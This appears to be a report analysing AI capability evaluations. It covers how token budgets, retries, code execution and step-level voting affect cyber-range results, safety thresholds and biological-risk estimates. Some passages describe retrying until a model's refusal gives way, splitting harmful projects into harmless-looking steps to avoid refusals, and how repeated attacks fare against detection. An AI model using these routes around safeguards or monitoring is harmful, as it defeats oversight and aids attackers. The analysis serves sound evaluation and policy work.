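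Larger token budgets greatly increase measured ability. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because the longest task in the set took people 12 hours when AISI described the set in May 2026. A larger budget also makes AI progress look faster. Over the previous year, the trend in these estimates was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

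### Cost per success

Irregular proposed a simple way to judge whether repeated or longer attempts are worth their price. The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt with budget B costs c(B) and succeeds with probability p(B), the expected cost per success is

c(B) / p(B).

AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed. With a very large one, much of the money goes to continuing attempts after the model has made a fatal mistake or run into a problem it cannot solve.

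Suppose a 2-million-token attempt costs $0.40 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, while a 50-million-token attempt costs $10 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The short attempts cost $8 per success and the long ones about $33. But these are averages over a set of tasks. If an attacker wants to break into one particular system, and the model cannot do it with 2 million tokens, no number of short attempts will succeed.

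Prices also vary widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable, so its low price does not mean a low cost per success. It occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got around the refusals, so retrying can overcome an unreliable safeguard as well as an unreliable capability.

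### Where a larger budget stops helping

AISI warned in March that its results covered only cyber tasks, and that evidence from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, suggested the gains might not continue for all software engineering. McFadyen and colleagues' results support that warning, since raising the SWE-Bench Pro budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) also says that the benefit of extra spending levels off sooner for agents than for people on most current tasks, but that this could change.

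AISI's July post reports a gain of about 25 percent on software tasks from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the result from McFadyen and colleagues, who started from the largest budgets in common use, where most of the benefit had already appeared.

A flat curve may reflect the limit of the model or of the test. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a different scaffold, better tools or a different split of the budget between longer attempts and more attempts might still produce gains. A flat curve is better evidence of inability than a single low score, but it applies only to the methods the evaluators tried.

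### The 32-step network range

AISI's hardest cyber tests are ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from end to end. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22.

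Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the person running the model. The 59 percent appears to be a relative increase in the number of steps completed. AISI later reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens, about 60 percent more than 9.8 steps. The larger budget got the model further, but it still completed only half of the attack on average.

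The first complete runs came two months later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 had not finished in any of its ten. If attempts are independent, a model with a 30 percent success rate needs seven attempts to have a better than 90 percent chance of finishing at least once. At the $85 that AISI gives for a run with Opus, seven attempts would cost about $600. Mythos Preview may well cost more, but many criminals could still afford several times that price.

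Later accounts give different counts for the same models:

| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
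| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two Mythos counts come from different versions of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that Anthropic supplied a newer version after the first tests. Ten attempts with each version are too few to show that the newer one was better at this range. If the two were equally good, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six 37 percent of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because the earlier version had never finished it.

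The Decoder, a technology news site, first reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts, and AISI reported three of ten in May. A chart that The Decoder reproduced from AISI's May results labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so AISI may have tested a different version the second time, but it did not say so. The difference of one completion could also easily be due to chance. The estimated time a human would need to complete the range also rose, from 14 hours in the original paper to about 20 in later posts.

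AISI's accounts also differ on whether progress levels off as token budgets grow. The original paper found no levelling off up to 100 million tokens, and in April AISI said that the earlier Mythos version was still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off before the limit, averaging a high number of steps but still fewer than 32, so neither larger budgets nor its greater ability made completion certain. They defined levelling off as a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling.

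### A harder range and a better model

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models finished it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes in twelve attempts make a true success rate much below 74 percent unlikely, and a model that reliable gains little from repeated attempts.

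*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. An inability argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have given a government little information about the models that followed.

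AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range was not easy for every recent model, but not how much the error helped GPT-6.2 Astra.

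### Why a threshold needs a budget

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify the number of tokens or attempts, or a success rate.

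Without those numbers, two careful evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. No model that AISI tested had finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped each run at 10 million would have recorded no completions for Mythos Preview, while AISI recorded three in ten at 100 million. Irregular and AISI may be a real example. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas AISI says its own results support OpenAI's view that the model meets the Critical threshold. Different targets, budgets or numbers of attempts could explain this, and a threshold that specified all three would make it easier to tell.

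*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 proposal for common thresholds across companies, includes a budget in its lowest cyber threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it completes The Last Ones at least once with 100 million tokens, using a fixed scaffold and a number of attempts chosen in advance. Higher thresholds cover the discovery of unknown software flaws and complete attacks on hardened targets. According to the proposal, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold, and Google DeepMind's is based on added harm rather than a specific capability.

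The proposal's rule is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval, the method the proposal names, one success is always enough to meet this requirement. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25 percent. The number of attempts therefore has a large effect. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would trigger the threshold 40 percent of the time with 10 attempts and 99 percent of the time with 100.

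That sensitivity may be acceptable for a threshold meant to trigger extra scrutiny. A regulator who wanted to ignore rare successes could, for example, require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5 percent. Three completions in ten attempts would then be enough, but two would not, because the interval for two runs from about 3 to 56 percent.

Testing models with a fixed budget makes them comparable, but an attacker may spend more. At July 2026 prices, 100 million tokens cost less than $100 on every model for which AISI gave a price. That number of tokens will become less of an obstacle as prices fall and newer models do more with each token. AISI recommends reporting success at several budgets, which would let a reader look up the result for a particular attacker's budget. A threshold could then specify an attacker and how much that attacker can spend, in addition to the standard budget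 used for comparison.

### When someone notices a failed attempt

The basic formula assumes that an attacker can keep trying. In a real network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, after which defenders can remove the intruder and close the way in. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that defenders notice a failure with probability q and end the attack. With unlimited attempts, the chance of eventual success, S, satisfies

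S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S,

because the attacker either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and starts again. Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Eventual success if p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even modest detection therefore sharply reduces the value of repeated attempts when p is small, but it does less against a reliable model. At p = 74 percent, the low end of the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the attacker succeeds at least 74 percent of the time even if defenders notice every failure. However, that estimate comes from a network without defenders, who would probably lower p as well.

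Detection also protects a single target better than a group of targets. With q at 10 percent, an attacker has a 9 percent chance of success against one company. Against twenty similar companies that do not warn one another, the chance of at least one success is 85 percent if the outcomes are independent. Attackers who do not care which company they succeed against can therefore still benefit from repeated attempts.

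Some failures limit further attempts even if nobody notices them, for example by crashing the target or consuming a material that is hard to replace. If an attacker can make only three attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3 percent, however much computing power the attacker can buy.

AISI's published results provide almost no evidence about q. The Last Ones and Zero Energy had no active defenders, and The Last Ones also had no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. Irregular tested evasion separately and found almost no change between GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 52 percent. Between the same two models, scores rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws. This is only one comparison between two models,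 but it suggests that models can get better at intrusion without getting correspondingly better at avoiding detection. In April, AISI said it planned to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, where evaluators could count how many failed attempts the defenders catch.

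## The Towers of Hanoi test: code and voting in place of long accurate reasoning

Repeated attempts work best when a verifier can pick out a success. Many long tasks have no such check along the way, so one wrong step can spoil everything after it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a thousand dependent steps about once in 23,000 tries. A model can get around this limit by writing a program that carries out the steps, or many copies of a model can vote on each one. The Towers of Hanoi, an old puzzle with a simple solution, illustrates both methods. They matter for safety because many harmful projects also involve long chains of steps, which accumulated errors might otherwise prevent a model from completing.

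### Where reasoning models failed

The puzzle has three pegs, with D disks stacked on the first in order of size and the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the third peg. Before the largest disk can move, the D − 1 disks above it must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to sit on top of it. If M(D) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

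M(D) = 2M(D − 1) + 1, which gives M(D) = 2^D − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, and 20 take 1,048,575.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a solution counted even if it was longer than necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but it began to fail at about eight disks, and its accuracy fell to zero as more were added. Every other reasoning model they tested also fell to zero accuracy at some puzzle size.

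The models failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the solution method, so they lacked the ability to carry out a known procedure accurately for long enough. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but warned that puzzles are a narrow sample of reasoning tasks.

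### What the critics replied

Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the real question was "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, three scientists at Pfizer, estimated that a model needs about eight tokens to write one move. The solution for 13 disks has 8,191 moves, so it would take about 65,528 tokens, more than the models could write.

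This explains the failures at 13 disks and above, but not why accuracy began to fall at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues read Apple's charts as showing up to 20,000 tokens of reasoning before the solution on moderately hard puzzles, and a 12-disk solution would still fit after that much reasoning.

Khan and colleagues also pointed out that small errors accumulate. A model with a 99.99 percent chance of getting each move right has only a 44 percent chance of solving 13 disks without a mistake. This can also explain a sudden collapse at smaller sizes, because adding a disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. The table shows this effect for a model with a constant 99.73 percent chance of getting each move right.

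| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.4% |

With only a few more disks, this hypothetical model goes from usually solving the puzzle to almost never solving it, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. However, a constant error rate does not fit all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, so its accuracy per move seems to have fallen as the puzzle grew.

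Another criticism, from Lawsen, was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot get across with the three-person boat that Apple used, so a model's failure in those cases doesn't measure its ability.

The replies weaken the claim about barriers to reasoning, but not the main observation that models working alone in text could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves. Later teams of agents had shared records and a proof checker, and this weakness did not prevent them from formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. The puzzle makes it easier to see what each aid of this kind contributes.

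### A short program in place of a long list

Writing a program to solve the Towers of Hanoi is a common beginner's exercise. The program needs only a few lines because it can treat the D-disk puzzle as two smaller puzzles with one move between them. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tested whether writing such a program would let models solve puzzles they otherwise failed. It used two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, with one reasoning model in each pair, and ran every condition five times. The table adds up the results for all four models.

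| Method | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the moves | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Write out the moves in stages, with notes | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Write code and work through it by hand | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Write code and run it in Python | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The last two rows show the effect of writing code separately from the effect of running it. Writing code made almost no difference when the model had to work out the code's output itself, but running the code in Python gave a perfect score at every size tested. For this puzzle, the Python interpreter can fully replace the model's own long accurate execution.

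Taking notes did not help models solve puzzles with more than seven disks, even though they could stop up to five times, record the position of the disks, and continue in a new answer. The models were making mistakes rather than running out of room, since a nine-disk solution takes about 4,000 tokens and even the most restricted model could write 8,000 at once. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) also gave models a memory tool without code and trained them to use it. Their ability extended to larger Hanoi puzzles less well than it did in the paper's other experiments.

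Code helped much less with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a row. None of the four models solved it with Python, even with three checkers of each colour, which takes only 15 moves. A computer can solve a puzzle that small by trying every possibility, so either the models wrote bad programs or the test misread their output.

Song and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved River Crossing four times out of five at every size up to 13 pairs. They say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but puzzles with seven or more pairs have no solution with those boats. Those scores must reflect a different boat size or a faulty check, so they are not evidence that code helped.

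Khan and colleagues used a solvable version with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had failed on much smaller versions and sometimes declared them "logically impossible". With Python, it first chose a method that did not work, found the error by simulating the crossing, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had Python but ran a faulty plan and presented the result as a solution. These are single examples, but they fit the Checker Jumping result. An interpreter runs a method accurately even if the method is wrong, so the model still has to choose a good one or test the one it has.

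An inability argument based on Apple's test would therefore depend on the model having no way to run code. This is hard to ensure, because even if a company gives its chatbot no code interpreter, a user can copy the program the chatbot writes and run it on any computer.

### MAKER: one move per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle without letting the models use code. They acknowledge that a program would solve it easily, but they wanted to find out how long a task language models can carry out by themselves. Their system, MAKER, splits the task into smaller parts, uses voting to choose answers and filters out suspicious ones.

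Decomposition means that each call to the model makes one move. The prompt gives the current position, the previous move and a rule that works for any even number of disks. The rule is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model returns its move and the new position, and the software passes both to the next call without the rest of the history.

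As Meyerson and colleagues added disks, models working this way kept about the same error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seemed to get worse when it wrote out the whole solution. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that the growing text, more than the larger puzzle, made each move harder.

Even with one call per move, a single mistake in a million moves ruins the solution. Each call receives only the current position, so the model can't detect that an earlier move was wrong. *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same kind of decomposition on Hanoi and Checker Jumping, calls this the "no-recovery bottleneck". MAKER therefore has to catch each mistake before the next move. It prompts the model for the same move several times and accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other.

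Before answers count as votes, the filter discards any that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, a step Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, but the error rate rose to around one in ten for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves when there should have been one under the rule, and kept revising its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Replacing a discarded answer takes only one more call.

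### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and replace every right vote with a wrong one and every wrong vote with a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Its probability is that of the original multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)^k, because it has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones. This holds for every winning sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

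1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If a task has s steps and the votes are independent, the chance of completing it without an error is the chance that the right answer wins a single vote, raised to the power s. With p = 0.99, the wrong answer wins a vote with probability 1/(1 + 99^k). For a million-step task, this gives the following results.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of completing a million steps |
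|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | about 10^−4365 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 10^−44 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes an average of 4.1 votes per step, so about four million calls make success nearly certain on a task that would otherwise certainly fail. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because at p = 0.99 each additional vote of lead allows about 99 times as many steps with the same chance of success.

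Voting works much better on single moves than on long stretches, because two copies of a model rarely write the same long sequence if each can go wrong at every step. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost is proportional to 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the chance of getting a step right and m is the number of steps per call. With p = 0.99, asking for 100 moves at a time instead of one about doubles the cost of reaching a 95 percent chance of success, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 17,000.

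### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated error rates and costs for several models from a sample of moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors but would have cost more overall. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

The researchers aimed for a 95 percent chance of completing the task and calculated that k = 3 would be enough. By the formula, k = 3 is enough if the model errs on fewer than about 0.36 percent of moves. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

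The voting run collected at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million. The shortest answer in the first round was 256 tokens, so the models must have written roughly 800 million tokens or more. Meyerson and colleagues say that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The Python program produces the same list of moves for practically nothing. Voting is therefore a very expensive substitute where code would work, and is valuable for tasks that nobody can write a program for.

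### What voting assumes

The calculation assumes that the task has already been broken into steps. For Hanoi, the researchers supplied both the steps and the rule for every move. Meyerson and colleagues call this separating execution from insight, the work of finding a plan. They also tried a version in which models break the problem into steps themselves and vote on how to do it. On multiplication, this version scored 100 percent with five-digit numbers and 95 percent with six-digit numbers. That is encouraging, but schoolchildren learn a standard way to break multiplication into steps, and a new scientific problem may not have one.

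The right answer must also be the most likely one at every step, and a high average accuracy can hide a step where it isn't. Suppose the model is 99.9 percent accurate on all but one of the million steps, and on that step it gives a particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With k = 3, the right answer wins that vote 23 percent of the time. Raising k to 10 lowers this to 2 percent, because a larger k makes the model's most common answer more likely to win.

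In the actual run, the vote came fairly close to failing at move 10,241, where the model often misread the bottom disk of a stack as the top one and proposed an illegal move. The right answer needed 18 rounds of voting to win. The wrong answers gave the same move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways. MAKER counts only exact matches, so this split their votes. The wrong answers were well formatted, so red-flagging would not reliably have removed them.

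If one copy of the model gets a difficult step of this kind wrong, other copies are likely to get it wrong too. Meyerson and colleagues had looked for such shared errors beforehand by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. But that result is still compatible with a shared-error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 moves in the full puzzle.

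In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more than the one or two moves expected if errors were independent. The number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, and red-flagging reduced it. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes or mixing different models to reduce the number further.

### Agents that fail on the same tasks

Shared errors are much more common in ordinary programming. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) tested 30 AI workers on 55 real software issues. Half the workers ran Claude Sonnet and half ran the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On 23 of the issues, at least half of the workers failed, which the researchers count as a majority-vote failure. On some issues, all 30 failed.

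The average worker failed on 35.6 percent of the issues. If every issue had been equally hard and the workers had failed independently, at least half of them would have failed together on only about four issues. They actually did so on 23, which gave voting an error rate of 41.8 percent. That is slightly worse than the average worker's, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding more workers of the same kind would not fix this, because they would find the same issues hard.

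The study is a severe test of voting for several reasons. All the workers came from one company's models, and the prompts varied little. The researchers counted how many workers failed but did not compare the code they wrote. In a vote between actual pieces of code, the wrong answers might differ from one another, as they did at move 10,241. Most importantly, each worker attempted a whole issue instead of a small step with a clear answer. The result shows that voting on whole programming tasks can fail badly, but it does not show whether voting on smaller pieces would.

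Theory supports the same distinction. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, note that if agents answer the same question, do a little better than chance and make independent errors, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of agents. Their theory deals with harder tasks, such as proofs and programs, which they represent as many small yes-or-no claims linked by checks. If a check on several claims passes, all of them are sound, but if it fails, it identifies the faulty claim only when the others are already known to be sound. Using methods from error-correcting codes, they calculate how many claims remain unsettled after agents and checks have exchanged results, and where an extra check would help most.

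The theory allows for agents that give no answer, checks that break down and messages that get lost. It assumes that any answer that arrives is correct, so it doesn't cover confident mistakes or shared failures. This gives another way to understand red-flagging, which turns some wrong answers into missing ones. A system can replace a missing answer by asking again, but it may build on a wrong one. Wrong answers that look normal limit the method, and neither the voting formula nor this theory covers them.

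### Tasks outside puzzles

Voting on small steps suits long jobs with a fixed written procedure, in which a short record contains everything the next step needs. Examples include copying details from millions of scanned forms into a database and applying a written rule to a large pile of documents. In these jobs, each step has one right answer that a competent reader would usually give, and nothing irreversible happens before the vote ends. A smudged form may still mislead every copy of a model in the same way. If the rules are so exact that the job needs no reading or judgement, an ordinary program is better.

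Tasks that call for a new plan only partly meet these conditions. An intruder in an unfamiliar company network can use programs to scan for computers or try a list of stolen passwords, and could have several models vote on the next command. But no rule determines the right command, and the agents that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied often kept the same mistaken assumption across retries. Copies of one model may well share such an assumption. Voting also doesn't help if the chosen action sets off an alarm.

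Low accuracy over long tasks is therefore weak support for an inability argument unless the evaluator has also given the model an interpreter and tried splitting the task into steps. The test should include small models, since one of them made all million moves. Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in splitting tasks, because a small model that sees only one narrow step is easier to audit and confine. But this could also help someone with a harmful project, since a model that sees only one harmless-looking step has little reason to refuse it.

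A company that hosts the model can see its traffic and could look for millions of nearly identical requests, each continuing from the last. Nobody is in a position to do this with an open-weight model, and Meyerson and colleagues estimated that an open-weight model was also the cheapest way to do the job.

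## Biological attack models: which stages have more than one route

A language model can use voting to complete a million steps when every step is text, but a biological attack would also require physical work, which voting cannot do. Sceptics therefore argue that AI adds little to biological risk, because attackers lack laboratory skill and materials more than they lack information. Much of this argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down.

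*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no good evidence that the public language models of the time made an attack meaningfully more likely than internet access alone did. It also argued that information is only one part of the chain, because harm also requires physical work. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), an earlier paper that introduced the biology questions O'Brien and colleagues later used, responded to a similar objection by arguing that physical obstacles might not last, because automation and outsourcing are making laboratory work more accessible. It also argued that some knowledge helps people get past them.

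The sceptics' bound holds if every route needs laboratory skill and the attacker cannot acquire or replace that skill. The first condition depends on how an attack divides into stages, and the second on how much of the skill AI can supply.

### Risk as a product of stages

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which proposed a cyber threshold based on a simulated network, could not set one for biology. To explain why, it writes the risk as

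risk = N × P × H,

where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and H is the expected number of casualties from a successful attack. The paper assigns no biological values to N or H, so the formula organises the problem without estimating the risk. Its six stages extend a five-stage scheme from OpenAI.

| Stage | Main type of barrier |
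|---|---|
| Ideation | Information |
| Acquisition | Physical work and screening |
| Enhancement | Tacit knowledge |
| Formulation | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivery | Physical and operational |
| Evasion | Institutional |

P is the product of the chances of completing each stage, where each chance is for a particular type of actor who has already completed the earlier stages. This makes the product exact even if actors who succeed at one stage are more likely to succeed at the next.

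The sceptical argument follows from multiplying the chances of success at each stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an actor has a 90 percent chance at ideation, 50 percent at enhancement and at evasion, and 10 percent at each of the other three stages. The chance of completing all six is 0.0225 percent, or about 1 in 4,400. A model that makes ideation certain raises it only to 0.025 percent. If the model also makes enhancement certain, the chance is still only 0.05 percent, because the actor has a one in a thousand chance of completing the three hardest stages.

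Some attacks may not need all six stages. For example, the scenario the paper matches to the companies' lower thresholds involves a novice and a known agent, which may not need enhancement. A stage the attacker can skip should be given a probability of 1, which alone would double the total in this example.

### A choice of routes within a stage

The paper then corrects its own product. It treats acquisition and delivery as choices among substitutable routes, so an attacker gets through the stage if any of them works. By the formula for alternative routes, three independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give the stage a chance of

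1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent.

An analyst who entered a single 10 percent for the stage would understate its chance by a factor of 2.71. Making the same mistake at both stages would understate the product by a factor of about seven (2.71²).

| Change to the invented example | Chance of completing every stage | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0225% | 1 |
| Ideation becomes certain | 0.025% | 1.1 |
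| Ideation and enhancement become certain | 0.05% | 2.2 |
| Acquisition and delivery have three routes each | 0.165% | 7.3 |
| The chances at acquisition, formulation and delivery double | 0.18% | 8 |

The fourth change corrects an estimate of how likely the attack already was, and involves no AI. If a model then makes ideation certain, it still multiplies the risk by 1.1, but the absolute increase is about seven times as large as before because the baseline risk is higher.

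The correction is appropriate only if the experts were estimating the chance of success by a single route. If they gave 10 percent as the chance of getting through acquisition by any means, their number already includes every route, and correcting it would count the alternatives twice.

The factor of seven also assumes that the routes are independent and that the attacker can try them all. Across two stages, the correction could range from 1, if the routes always succeed or fail together, to 9, if no two ever succeed in the same circumstances.

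### Novices at the bench

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was still unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial of this question, which provides the strongest evidence that skill still holds novices back. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory without human guidance. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers,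 and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The sequence was very hard for novices with or without AI, but the trial does not rule out that models double their chance of success. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

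Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7 against 62.5 percent), but leaving out those who dropped out weakens the comparison between randomised groups.

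A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If that gain compounded over three stages, the chance of completing all three would be multiplied by 2.9. But the same analysis estimated a ratio of only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, so the data show no sign of such compounding.

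Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better from demonstrations than from text. Participants could also attempt each task as often as they liked, but repeated attempts are a weaker substitute here than in software because each one takes time in the lab.

The trial covers only the middle of the chain. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which left out acquisition, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether acquisition or delivery has several routes.

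### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Bad advice from the models partly explains the low completion rate, which might otherwise seem to show only that participants lacked manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The researchers, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, looked closely at one task in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting the bench work.

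In the group with models, 60 people requested materials and 12 completed the task. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials, and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent. The original analysis implied a rate of 21 percent because it recorded 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several materials, only some of which were correct.

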